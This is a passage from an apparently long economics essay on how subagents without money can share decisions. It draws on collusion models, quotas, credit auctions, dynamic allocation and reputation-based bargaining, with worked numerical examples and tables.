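| Drawn afresh each period | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Stay the same with probability 0.9 | 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Permanent | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The last three columns apply when the two firms' costs differ in the odd period, and assume the smallest give-back that works. With fresh draws, giving back market share costs the pair nothing on average, because the firm that receives it is just as likely to be the cheaper one. With persistent costs, the give-back usually moves work to the more expensive firm. With permanent costs, it always moves work to the more expensive firm, and the extra cost exactly cancels the saving.

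The range of workable give-backs narrows as costs become more persistent, because the two types value the exchange more similarly. With fresh draws, both types expect a margin of 1.5 next period. A low-cost firm has a margin of 2 today, so it will give up a lot of future share for present share, while a high-cost firm has a margin of 1 today and would rather wait. If costs are permanent, each firm's margin is the same in both periods, so both types will accept the same exchange.

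Athey and Bagwell's draft proves that some odd–even rotation earns more than equal sharing whenever δ is above the threshold for equal sharing and costs are not completely permanent. Like the dynamic pivot mechanism, their construction keeps a firm honest even if it already knows the other's report, so the firms' beliefs about each other don't matter.

But the gain can be tiny. In the draft's first example, the costs are again 1 and 2 and stay the same with probability 0.9, but the price is only 2.2. Equal sharing requires a δ of at least 0.754. At δ = 0.764, the best rotation gives the firm with the lower cost 57.8% of the market in odd periods and 43.2% in even ones. Shifting more of the market in odd periods would require giving back more in even ones, and a firm that still had a low cost in the even period would then undercut the price instead of accepting so small a share.

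More patient firms can use a rotation that depends on a longer history of reports. At δ = 0.854, the lower-cost firm serves the whole market in odd periods, and its share in the next even period depends on the last two rounds of reports. If the firms reported the same cost in the earlier round and only one reported a low cost in the later round, that firm keeps 63% of the market. If it alone reported a low cost in both rounds, it keeps 15%. If it alone reported a low cost in the earlier round and both firms reported the same cost in the later round, it gets nothing. The firms thus postpone part of the repayment in the hope of a tie, when repayment would cost them nothing.

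| Arrangement in the draft's examples | Average production cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1.50 | 0% |
| Odd–even rotation, δ = 0.764 | 1.494 | 2% |
| Rotation with longer memory, δ = 0.854 | 1.41 | 36% |
| Lower limit for that rotation as δ approaches 1 | 1.37 | 52% |
| First-best | 1.25 | 100% |

Patience alone can't close the remaining gap, because the firms ignore their current costs in every even period. The draft's calculations also show that the largest possible gain from a rotation approaches zero as costs become more persistent. To do better, the firms must report in every period and keep a longer record of favours. Quota schemes keep such a record by limiting how often each subagent may make a particular claim.

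### First-best sharing when patience outweighs persistence

With two firms and two possible costs, Athey and Bagwell find that the firms can reach the first-best if and only if they are patient relative to the persistence of their costs. The firms report their costs in every period, and the one with the lower cost always serves the whole market. They repay favours only in periods when their costs are equal.

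The draft gives an example with costs of 1 and 2, a price of 2.1 and a discount factor of δ = 0.69. A low cost stays low with probability 0.7, and a high cost stays high with probability 0.5. One firm is always "favoured" and can get more than half of the market when both firms report the same cost.

| Last period's reports | Favoured firm | Its share if both costs are now low | Its share if both costs are now high |
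|---|---|---|---|
| One low, one high | The one that reported high | 100% | 50% |
| Both low | Chosen by a coin flip | 86% | 100% |
| Both high | Chosen by a coin flip | 70% | 50% |

Suppose firm A reports a high cost and firm B reports a low one, so B serves the whole market. If both have low costs in the next period, A serves the whole market in return, and the pair loses nothing because their costs are equal. If B is again the cheaper firm, it serves the whole market again and A remains favoured. If A is cheaper, it serves the whole market anyway, and B becomes the favoured firm.

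These firms are only slightly more patient than the 0.688 threshold for equal sharing. But the example is fairly easy, because costs change often and the price is so close to the high cost that a high-cost firm can gain a margin of only 0.1 by lying. In the earlier illustration with a price of 3, this margin was ten times as large, and one period of favourable ties wasn't enough to deter lying.

To check such a scheme, Athey and Bagwell calculate what each type of firm expects to earn after every combination of last period's reports. They then test whether any type would gain by lying or undercutting. They give no general formula for the patience required, because there are so many possible schemes, but they find schemes that work over a wide range of parameter values. As in trade with money, the patience needed for efficiency rises with persistence.

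Exact efficiency also depends on ties, where the group does equally well whichever firm does the work. Athey and Bagwell's supplement notes that such ties may not exist. If customers see the firms' products as different, or if each firm's unit cost rises with the amount it produces, there is usually one best way to divide the market even when the firms have the same costs. Any repayment then wastes something, so some inefficiency should remain at every δ below 1, although it should shrink as the firms become more patient. Subagents that were good at different things would face the same difficulty, because one might never be able to give way to the other without a loss to the group.

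### Why permanent types lead to rigidity

If firms with permanent costs reported them once and the cheapest firm then served the market forever, every firm would want to claim the lowest cost. Let M be the total share that a firm gets over the whole relationship, with later periods discounted. If the price is always r, a firm with cost c earns (r − c)M. Its margin is positive whatever its cost, so it will make whichever report brings the largest M. Honest reporting is therefore possible only if every report leads to the same M.

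The firms can still vary the timing of their shares. In the odd–even illustration with permanent costs, a share of 0.9 followed by 0.06 has the same discounted total as two shares of 0.5. But changing when a firm produces saves nothing if its cost never changes. So at a fixed price, no honest scheme has a lower expected production cost than equal sharing.

Colluding firms have to cut prices to give those with lower costs more of the market. A low-cost firm will accept a lower price for a larger share more readily than a high-cost firm will, so price cuts can separate the two. The cuts benefit the firms only if the savings in production exceed the lost revenue.

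Athey and Bagwell answer this with the same kind of payoff equivalence argument that underlies the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Here it implies that, before a firm learns its cost, its expected profit is

(profit of the type with the highest cost) + (average of M(c) × F(c)/f(c) over all costs),

where F(c) is the probability that a firm's cost is below c, and f(c) is the density of costs at c. The second term appears because giving market share to type c also raises the profit of every cheaper type that could copy it. The ratio F(c)/f(c) measures how many cheaper types benefit, relative to the number at c itself.

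If F is log-concave, which means that this ratio never falls as c rises, the second term is larger when firms with higher costs get more of the market. Uniform and normal distributions both have this property. But firms will report their costs honestly only if a higher cost never brings a larger total share, so the best they can do is give every type the same share. Equal sharing at price r also maximises the first term, since it gives the type with the highest cost as much business as is compatible with honest reporting, at the highest possible price. If the firms are patient enough to deter undercutting, their best arrangement is therefore a rigid price and equal shares. The same is true without log-concavity if r is far enough above the highest cost, because the first term then outweighs the second.

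Suppose two firms have permanent costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If r is just above 1, equal sharing gives each firm an average profit of about 0.25 per period, and a higher r gives them more. If the cheaper firm always serves the market, the average is only 1/6, however high r is. A firm with a cost of 1 then never sells, so it loses nothing by undercutting any price above 1. Prices therefore can't exceed 1 when production is efficient, and profits are lower still because firms must have a reason to report their costs honestly.

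The firms would do better in the price war that Athey and Bagwell use as a punishment than under efficient production. A firm with cost c strictly between 0 and 1 expects (1 − c)/2 per period in the price war but only (1 − c)²/2 under efficient production.

Efficient production can also be hard to sustain, because each firm wants its rival to think that its costs are high, so that the rival will charge more later. At δ = 0.9, a firm with a cost of 0.2 would open with a price of about 0.93, compared with 0.60 in a one-off contest. With uniform costs, the opening prices still reveal which firm has the lower cost. With some other distributions, patient firms would inflate their opening prices so much that a lower-cost firm might charge more than a higher-cost one, and the efficient arrangement would break down.

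The draft shows that rigidity is also nearly optimal when costs change very rarely. With two possible costs, L and H, and a price r, this holds if (r − H)/(H − L) exceeds the probability of the high cost H. In the illustration with costs of 1 and 2 and a price of 3, the ratio is 1 and the probability is 1/2, so the condition is met. As costs become more persistent, the most any arrangement can earn approaches what equal sharing earns.

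Complete rigidity depends partly on customers buying the same amount at every price. If they buy less when the price rises, the supplement finds that one fixed price isn't always best, although it still is if demand responds only weakly. Even with a stronger response, the firms often have reason to treat a range of costs alike. Economies of scale make it cheaper for one firm to do all the work, but under log-concavity and some conditions on how costs vary, equal sharing still beats every scheme that never gives the highest-cost type more than an equal share.

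### When sorting is worth a price war

Without log-concavity, an initial period of low prices can be worthwhile. In an example from Athey and Bagwell's draft, permanent costs run from 0 to 1 and the reservation price is 1.2. A firm has a 93% chance of a cost in the top third, and most of the remaining 7% is in the bottom third. Shifting more of the market to the few firms with very low costs would save a lot. And because most firms have high costs, little is gained by protecting the profits that low-cost firms can earn by copying high-cost ones.

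In the first period, a firm with a cost below 2/3 charges a low price, and a firm with a higher cost charges 1.2. From then on both charge 1.2, but if only one firm charged the low price in the first period, it gets the larger share of the market for good. At δ = 0.9, the split is about 62% to 38%. If the smaller share were any lower, the firm receiving it might prefer to undercut its rival and face the price war. The low price is low enough that a high-cost firm won't charge it to get the larger share.

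This arrangement works at every δ at which equal sharing works, and in the example it earns the firms more. The draft doesn't establish that it is the best arrangement. A third price level could give firms with the highest costs even less of the market, but it would also treat costs within the top third differently, where log-concavity holds and equal treatment is better. In this example, two levels beat every three-level scheme of the kind Athey and Bagwell consider.

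To an outsider, these firms would appear to fight a short price war and then settle into stable, unequal market shares. Athey and Bagwell compare this with the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, where Archer Daniels Midland started a price war in the early 1990s. Two subagents with fixed priorities could similarly have one damaging conflict at the start that decides how they divide control from then on.

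## Quotas, tokens and shifting influence across many decisions

A quota fixes in advance how often each subagent may claim to care strongly, so every such claim leaves fewer for later.

Suppose two subagents disagree every day about how to spend the evening, and only one can get its way. Getting its way is worth either 3 or 1 to each subagent, with equal probability, drawn independently each day. They have no money. If they treat each evening separately, both will always claim to care strongly, and no rule that induces honest reports beats a coin flip, which gives the winner 2 on average. In the first-best outcome, the subagent that cares more wins. The evening is then worth 3 unless both care weakly, so the average is 2.5.

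### One strong claim for two evenings

Suppose two evenings are linked, and each subagent has exactly one strong claim to use on either of them. A strong claim beats a weak one, and a coin flip settles ties. Using the strong claim raises a subagent's chance of winning by 1/2 whatever the other subagent claims: from 1/2 to 1 against a weak claim, and from 0 to 1/2 against a strong one. This is worth 1.5 on an evening the subagent values at 3, but only 0.5 on an evening it values at 1, so a subagent with one evening of each kind will use its strong claim on the evening it values at 3.

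The average value rises to 2.25. Half the time, the two claims fall on different evenings and each subagent wins the evening it chose. That evening is worth 3 to the subagent unless it valued both evenings at 1, so the average is 2.5. The other half of the time, the claims fall on the same evening, coin flips settle both evenings, and the average is 2.

The remaining loss comes from subagents that care equally about both evenings and have to misstate how much they care about one of them. Over longer stretches, the share of evenings a subagent cares strongly about gets closer to one half, so the quota forces fewer lies.

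| Evenings linked | Strong claims each | Average value per evening | Share of the possible gain over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 2.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.38 | 75% |
| 100 | 50 | 2.46 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.49 | 97% |

For K evenings, the loss is roughly 0.4/√K, so halving it takes four times as many evenings.

The subagents don't need to know their values in advance. If the two evenings arrive one at a time, each subagent uses its claim on the first if it cares strongly and otherwise saves it. The average is still 2.25, but the first evening reaches the full 2.5 and the second only 2, because the claims left for the second evening depend on how much each subagent cared about the first. Saving takes some patience, since a subagent that values the first evening at 1 and expects the second to be worth 2 saves its claim only if δ is at least 1/2.

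### The linking theorem

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that quotas work for any decision with finitely many options and types. Their target is any rule that is efficient before the subagents learn their types, meaning that no other rule would give one subagent a higher expected payoff without lowering another's. They link K independent copies of the decision. Each subagent reports a type for every copy, and must report each type as often as its known probability predicts. The mechanism then applies the target rule as if the reports were true. As K grows:

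- There is an equilibrium in which subagents lie only as much as their quotas force them to, and the chance that any given decision departs from the target shrinks to zero.
- A subagent that is as honest as its quota allows gets close to its target payoff per decision, whatever the others do.
- Every equilibrium gives all subagents close to their target payoffs.
- The most that any member of a colluding group can gain shrinks to zero.

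Their argument for honesty begins with the quota, which lets a subagent lie only by swapping its reports between decisions. Since the decisions are independent copies, a swap doesn't change what the other subagents can expect. If swapping made a subagent better off, a rule with the same swap built in would help that subagent without hurting the others, which is impossible if the target rule is efficient. The argument uses no transfers and no common scale for comparing the subagents' utilities.

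Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found that the original definition of "as honest as possible" allowed too few lies. The theorem holds with a looser limit, and the share of lies still goes to zero.

The theorem also covers a buyer and a seller who bargain over many objects at once. A seller might by chance have high costs for nearly all of them and not want to take part, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let each party see the full set of outcomes and then accept or reject all of it. Rejections become very rare as K grows. The parties can't reject single trades, because they could then lie about some objects and back out of the trades that turned out badly.

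Like the dynamic pivot mechanism, this result requires private values and types that are independent across subagents. It also requires that types be independent across decisions and that payoffs add up across them. Whoever sets the quota must know how often each type occurs. If a subagent cares strongly on 70% of evenings, a quota of 50% stops it from saying so on 20% of evenings, however many are linked. With three or more subagents, some could time their claims to hurt another, so the mechanism also checks combinations of reports and substitutes random reports for any that look coordinated.

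### When types persist

A quota limits how often a subagent makes a claim but not when. This matters once types persist, because past reports then help to predict future ones. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, use an example of two colluding firms to show how a subagent can exploit this.

To put numbers on their example, suppose that one firm's cost is 1 or 3, the other's is 2 or 4, and the price is 6. Each cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, and each firm must report each of its costs half the time. Under honest reporting, the second firm serves the market only when its cost is 2 and its rival's is 3. That happens in 25% of periods, so its profit averages 1 per period.

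The second firm can do better by ignoring its own cost. It reports 2 whenever its rival reported 3 in the previous period, and 4 otherwise. This meets the quota, but its low reports nearly always coincide with its rival's high ones. It serves the market in 45% of periods and earns 1.35, while the honest rival's profit falls from 3.25 to 2.65.

This trick doesn't work between the two subagents with the evenings, because a strong claim raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever the other one claims. Persistence still increases their loss, because long runs of strong evenings exhaust a quota sooner. If intensities stay the same from one evening to the next with probability 0.9, the subagents need about nine times as many evenings to get the loss as low as it would be with independent intensities.

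Escobar and Toikka's solution, a credible reporting mechanism, tests the timing of reports as well as their frequency. It groups periods by everyone's previous reports and the others' current reports, and checks each group separately. One group, for instance, contains the periods in which the previous reports were 3 and 4 and the first firm again reports 3. An honest second firm would report 2 in about 10% of these periods. The firm in the example does so in all of them and fails the test. From then on, the mechanism replaces the firm's reports with random ones that follow the known pattern of its costs.

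If the test checked only that the two firms' reports are unrelated, the second firm's trick would make its honest rival fail too. Under the finer test, an honest subagent almost certainly passes whatever the others do, and the reports it faces look like honest ones. Each subagent can therefore secure nearly its target payoff by telling the truth. Because the target is efficient, no subagent can get much more unless another gets less, so all equilibria are close to efficient.

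The tests need long blocks of periods to be accurate, so subagents must be patient enough to care about the end of a block nearly as much as its beginning. If no mechanism controls the subagents' actions, patience also helps the threat of punishment deter them. A subagent that departs from the agreed action gets bad outcomes for a while, and then cooperation resumes on terms that favour those who punished it.

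Under mild conditions on the payoffs, players can get as close to efficiency as desired if δ is high enough, though still below 1. Escobar and Toikka give no formula for how high δ must be, and they don't promise exact efficiency, which Athey and Bagwell's two firms could reach. The result also requires every type to recur, so it doesn't cover types that never change. *Prior-free dynamic allocation* (2022) notes that Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas and Escobar and Toikka's tests both depend on stable long-run frequencies, which a subagent would not have if its priorities shifted permanently.

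### Credits instead of quotas

Artificial credits remove the need for a central record of how often each type occurs. Each subagent starts with a budget of credits and bids some of them every evening. The highest bidder wins and loses the credits it bid. Credits have no other use, so the only downside of a high bid is less influence later.

In *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, Csóka (2026) calculated what a subagent can secure in this auction if it knows only how its own types are distributed. With equal budgets and identical distributions, each of n subagents can get nearly 1/n of the first-best value over a long enough series, even if all the others collude against it. In the evening example, that share is 1.25 each, which adds up to the full 2.5. When budgets or distributions differ, the auction may fall short of the first-best value, but no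 feasible arrangement could raise every subagent's equilibrium payoff by a factor of more than 1.283. The proof assumes that types don't persist.

Other researchers compare each subagent's payoff with its "ideal utility", which is what it would get if it won its share of rounds and those were the rounds it valued most. Subagents often can't all reach this benchmark because their needs clash. If many subagents each need the resource in a small random share of rounds, and the shares add up to one, at best each gets about 63% of its ideal. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to guarantee each subagent half of its ideal. If there is one credit per round in total and every win costs at least two credits, the others can afford to block a subagent in at most half of the rounds.

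*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee to 62.5%. In its mechanism, each subagent either requests the resource or doesn't, and a random draw picks the winner. If k subagents request it, the winner pays an amount proportional to k/(k + 1), so a contested win costs up to twice as much as an uncontested one. The guarantee is nearly the best possible for large groups with rare needs, but it is weak for two subagents that disagree every evening. Each one's ideal is 1.5 per evening, and 62.5% of that is 0.94, less than the 1 each would get from coin flips.

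Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, showed that for any bounded distributions of values, the gap between the best possible mechanism and the first-best is at most of order 1/√T over T rounds, or √(1 − δ) with discount factor δ. The gap shrinks faster, like 1/T or 1 − δ, when values vary smoothly and the subagents' ranges overlap, because the planner can then reward or penalise a subagent in rounds where values are nearly equal, with little loss to the group.

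Exact ties, which are common in the evening example, help even more because the planner can use them to repay favours without reducing total value, as Athey and Bagwell's firms did. With discounting, the gap then becomes exponentially small as patience grows. Over a fixed number of evenings, it can't shrink faster than 1/T, but that is much faster than the 0.4/√K of a plain quota.

### One informed subagent

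Quotas and credit budgets are convenient rules, but not usually the best ones for a given level of patience. Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, found the best rule for a simpler case, where only one side has private information. Suppose one subagent controls the evening by default, and everyone knows that it loses 2 units of value whenever it gives the evening up. The evening is worth 3 or 1 to the other subagent, with equal chance, and only that subagent knows which. To maximize total value, a planner should hand over the evening only when it is worth 3. With money, charging the other subagent 2 for the evening would achieve this immediately.

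Without money, the planner has to reward honesty with future evenings. Guo and Hörner track these rewards with a promise U, the average value per evening that the informed subagent can expect from now on. At the first-best it would get 3 on half of all evenings, so U would be 1.5. With δ = 0.9 and types drawn afresh each evening, the promise falls from 1.5 to 1.44 if the subagent takes tonight and rises to 1.56 if it passes. The difference is just enough to make a subagent that values tonight at 1 willing to pass.

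The promise keeps moving in this way, and the planner makes the efficient choice for as long as the promise allows. But the planner can deliver an average of 2 only by handing over every evening, and an average of 0 only by never handing one over. Once the promise reaches 0 or 2, it stays there and reports no longer affect the planner's decisions. Guo and Hörner prove that the promise always reaches one of these values, so the efficient phase always gives way to permanent inefficiency.

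The odds of the two endings have a simple form. With a high value h, a low value l and a cost c,

(chance of ending with nothing) / (chance of ending with everything) = ((c − l)/l) / ((h − c)/h).

In the example, the informed subagent ends up with nothing 75% of the time and everything the other 25%. Both outcomes eliminate the gain from cooperation, because handing over an evening regardless of its value brings an average benefit of 2 and a loss of 2.

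In an earlier version of *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2015) point out that these odds don't depend on patience. More patient subagents only take longer to get there. The average loss is of order 1 − δ, compared with √(1 − δ) for a fixed number of tokens. The same paper cites calculations by Hauser and Hopenhayn showing that when two parties exchange favours, counting every favour equally can reduce the surplus by up to 30%.

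Honest reports are harder to obtain when a subagent's values persist from round to round. Guo and Hörner illustrate this with an example that has two rounds, no discounting, values of 3 or 1, and a cost of 2.25. A quota would let the informed subagent claim one of the two rounds. Their better rule offers it the first round. If it passes, it gets the second with a probability just high enough to make a low-value subagent willing to pass.

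| Chance that the value stays the same | Chance of getting the second round after passing | Total gain with a quota of one | Total gain with the better rule | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.86 (6/7) | 78% | none, so no quota offered | 0 | 0.75 |

When values persist, a subagent with a low value today expects a low value tomorrow too, so the planner has to promise it a larger share of tomorrow, and most of that share is wasted. Guo and Hörner calculate that, over an infinite horizon, persistence brings on the permanent inefficiency sooner. The best rule then gives the informed subagent a number of evenings that it may claim in a row without justification. Each evening it passes up adds more evenings to the end of the row, when its value is more likely to have recovered. Values that reliably alternate cause no difficulty,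 because the subagent can choose between all the odd evenings and all the even ones.

### Why influence drifts

Economists found this drift earlier, in contracts that insure people against losses only they can observe. Thomas and Worrall (1990) and Atkeson and Lucas (1992) analysed long-run arrangements by tracking the future utility promised to each person. Guo and Hörner report that in Thomas and Worrall's contract, the insured person's promised utility eventually falls without limit with probability one, which economists call immiseration. Guo and Hörner's informed subagent is not certain to be ruined, because it may instead end up with everything.

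The drift amounts to a change in how much each subagent's utility counts. Let W(U) be the highest total gain available when the promise is U. At that point the planner acts as if the informed subagent's utility had a weight of

1 − W′(U),

where W′ is the slope of W and the other subagent's utility has a weight of 1. The planner starts at the top of the curve, where the slope is zero and both weights are equal. Each time the informed subagent takes an evening its weight falls, and each time it passes its weight rises.

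Thomas and Worrall found that the slope in such problems does not rise or fall on average, so neither does the weight. In the example, the weight starts at 1 and ends at either 2/3 or 2. At 2/3, even an evening worth 3 counts for only 2, which no longer exceeds the cost. At 2, an evening worth 1 counts for enough to cover the cost. The average of the two endings is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, which equals the starting weight. Honest reporting requires the weight to respond to reports, so the weight can settle only where the planner has stopped using them.

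### Does the whole maximise one weighted sum?

If a group of subagents always maximised one fixed weighted sum of their utilities, an observer could treat it as a single agent with a single utility function. The quota for two evenings does not maximise any such sum with positive weights. Suppose each evening is worth 3 to subagent A and 1 to subagent B. A uses its strong claim on the first evening and wins. B has saved its claim, so it wins the second, although their preferences have not changed. With weights a on A's utility and b on B's, the first choice requires 3a ≥ b and the second requires b ≥ 3a, so b must equal 3a. When each evening is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, the same reasoning gives a = 3b. No positive weights satisfy both equations.

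A sum with fixed weights can still describe how the arrangement is chosen. Before anyone knows their types, Guo and Hörner's planner gives both subagents equal weight and picks the best plan among those that keep reports honest. Judged by those same weights, some of the plan's later choices look like mistakes. On the second evening in the quota example, equal weights would favour A. A planner who reconsidered then would want to break the promise to B, but if B had expected this, it would have had no reason to pass on the first evening.

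*Why Not Subagents?* arrived at a single utility maximiser in an example with known utilities. When types are private and there is no money, the best contract may instead shift influence according to past reports, much as wealth moves between the traders in Wentworth's market. Transfers can avoid these shifts in influence, since a subagent that gives way can receive money or credit with outside value while the decision rule stays the same.

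How far the group departs from a fixed sum depends on how patient the subagents are and how persistent their types are. With a quota over 100 evenings and fresh types each evening, the subagent that cares less wins on only about two evenings on average, so equal weights predict nearly all of the pair's choices. Escobar and Toikka's equilibria also keep every subagent's expected future payoff close to its original target throughout, because the record resets at the start of each block. Patient subagents whose types keep changing can therefore come close to the first-best without large or lasting shifts in influence.

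However, consistent behaviour is weak evidence of efficiency. Once the promise in Guo and Hörner's model has reached 0 or 2, the same subagent gets its way every evening. An observer who saw only those evenings could fit a fixed set of weights to them perfectly, even though the pair in the example would already have lost all further gains from cooperation.

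## Reputation and delay in bargaining

Quotas, credits and payment rules work only if subagents can rely on the rules staying in force. Without such rules, subagents still remember what others did and use it to predict what those others will do next. A subagent's reputation is what others believe about its lasting type, given its past behaviour. A type can be a private value or cost, or a fixed way of behaving, such as always keeping promises.

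Reputation can make a promise credible, because a party that breaks its word loses the others' trust. It also gives parties a reason to hide how much they would be willing to give up, or to pretend they will never compromise.

### A patient party facing short-lived ones

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes a firm that serves a new customer every period. The firm chooses how much effort to put in, and the customer chooses between a tailored product and a standard one.

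| | Tailored product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

In a single meeting, the firm always does better with low effort, so the customer buys the standard product and each side gets a payoff of 1. If the firm is patient and customers keep coming, its average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium.

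Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a type that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate this type. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most 50%. If the firm then makes a high effort, the probability that it is the high-effort type at least doubles. After six doublings, this probability has risen from 1% to 64%, and customers must expect high effort. At most six customers therefore buy the standard product, and the firm gets 2 from each of the others. With δ = 0.99, the firm's average payoff is at least 1.88 in every equilibrium.

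Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result. If others think there is any chance that the long-lived player always follows the strategy to which it would most like to commit, then the player gets nearly the payoff of that commitment, or more, in every equilibrium, provided it is patient enough.

The maximum number of customers who buy the standard product while the firm builds its reputation grows slowly as the committed type becomes rarer. If that type's probability is one in a million, the maximum is 19, and the guarantee at δ = 0.99 is still 1.65. Patience affects the guarantee more. At δ = 0.9, even with a probability of 1%, the guarantee is only 1.06, barely above what the firm gets with no reputation.

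Others must also be able to see what the party would do. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which customers decide whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. If no customer ever buys, the firm can never show how hard it would work, and it may earn nothing forever. A subagent that the others never trust with control would be in the same position.

### When both sides are long-lived

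A customer who buys once cares only about the effort she expects today, but a long-lived opponent also considers how its response will affect later periods. Mailath and Samuelson show how this can make a reputation useless.

In their example, adapted from Schmidt, two parties, Fay and Gus, meet every period. If Fay cooperates, Gus can either help her, which gives each of them 10, or take advantage of her, which gives him 9 and her −7. If Fay withdraws, neither gets more than 1. Both do best when Fay cooperates and Gus helps.

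But Gus thinks there is a 10% chance that Fay is an odd type who cooperates as long as he alternates between helping and taking advantage, and withdraws forever if he breaks the pattern. By alternating, Gus averages 9.5. By always helping, he would expect at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. So he alternates, and Fay averages 1.5 instead of 10. Gus is certain that Fay will cooperate next period, but he doesn't know what she would do if he broke the pattern. She can't reassure him by cooperating, because the odd type would cooperate too.

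The opponent has no reason for this fear if the reputation is for an action that already holds it to the minimum it can secure for itself, since no punishment could be worse. For example, if an incumbent firm fights every entrant, a rival that stays out earns nothing and cannot be punished further. In such cases the guarantee holds again, provided the incumbent is far more patient than its rival. A reputation for toughness is therefore often easier to establish between long-lived parties than one for helpfulness.

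Atakan and Ekmekci note in *Reputation with Long Run Players* that reputation results may fail when both players are equally patient, meaning that they have the same discount factor. They recover such results for games in which the players move in turn and the advantage of moving first is as large as possible.

### Why reputations fade

Customers often see only the results of a firm's effort, which also depend on luck. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proved that in this situation, a firm can't forever keep a reputation for behaviour that it would abandon if it met customers only once.

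If an ordinary firm always made a high effort, customers would expect the same results from it as from the committed type. They would then learn nothing about its type from a bad result, and the firm would lose nothing by it, so the firm would cut its effort now and then. This makes bad results slightly more common than they would be with the committed type, and over enough periods customers work out which type they face. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends the result to long-lived opponents whose beliefs the firm can't observe.

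A firm's reputation can fade without violating Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which concerns a patient firm's expected payoff at the start. Suppose customers see a good result two-thirds of the time after high effort and one-third of the time after low effort. If they know that the firm is ordinary, the only equilibrium is low effort forever, with a payoff of 1. If they are unsure of its type and δ is high enough, the firm can expect more than 1.75 at the start. Yet Mailath and Samuelson report that in some equilibria of this kind, the firm almost certainly ends up exerting low effort in every period. The decline comes so late that, after discounting, it has almost no effect on the firm's expected payoff at the start, but customers who arrive after the decline still get low effort.

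If customers see effort perfectly, a reputation can last, because a single lapse reveals the firm's type. Otherwise a lasting reputation needs a new source of doubt about that type. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which the firm's type can change. Customers' short memories also supply doubt. In Liu's model, as described by Mailath and Samuelson, each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period, and the firm repeatedly builds its reputation and then exploits it.

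### Pretending to be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies two sides that must agree on how to divide a surplus of 1. Both know what the surplus is worth, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. But each side i has probability zᵢ of being stubborn, which means it always demands the share αᵢ and never accepts less. The two demands add up to more than 1.

Abreu and Gul show that when both sides can make offers frequently, a flexible side can effectively only imitate a stubborn one or give in. A side that reveals its flexibility while the other might still be stubborn ends up conceding almost immediately. Each side therefore holds out and hopes that the other will concede, and the order and exact timing of offers don't affect the outcome.

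The rate at which they concede follows from a balance of costs and gains. Suppose side j thinks about holding out a little longer. It would get 1 − αᵢ by conceding now, so waiting costs it rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) per unit of time, where rⱼ is its discount rate. If side i concedes in the meantime, j gets αⱼ, which is α₁ + α₂ − 1 more than it would get by conceding. If i conceded too slowly, j would give in at once, and if i conceded too quickly, j would never give in. The two effects balance when i concedes at the rate

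λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Only flexible sides concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn. If each side demands 0.6, has a discount rate of 0.1 and is stubborn with probability 0.01, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2.

| Time since the demands | Chance that there is still no deal | Chance that a side still holding out is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
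| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 55% |
| 23 | 0.01% | 100% |

After −ln(0.01)/0.2, or about 23 units of time, every flexible side has conceded, and any remaining deadlock is permanent. Such deadlocks are very rare, and the average wait is only about 2.5 units, but the delay still destroys a fifth of the surplus. A flexible side is willing to concede at the start, which would give it 0.4, so it also expects 0.4 from holding out. Together the two sides expect 0.8 instead of 1. If each demanded 0.8, they would together expect only 0.4.

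Making stubborn types rarer doesn't reduce the loss in this symmetric case, because the concession rate doesn't depend on how common they are. If each side is stubborn with probability one in a million, the longest possible deadlock between flexible sides rises to about 69 units of time, and they still lose a fifth of the surplus.

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested the model in the laboratory and found that some subjects did imitate the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced, while others were accommodating from their first demand.

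### When the delay disappears

The loss shrinks if one side can choose a more modest demand. Suppose the second side asks for 0.5 instead of 0.6 and nothing else changes, including the 1% chance that it is stubborn. The first side now concedes at a rate of 0.4 and the second at 0.5. The second side would therefore convince its opponent that it is stubborn after about 9 units of time, while the first would need about 12.

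These dates must match in equilibrium, because a flexible side gives in once it is certain that the other is stubborn. The first side makes up the difference by conceding immediately with probability of about 60%. The second side then expects 0.46, up from 0.4 when it demanded 0.6. The first side expects 0.5, so the total loss falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

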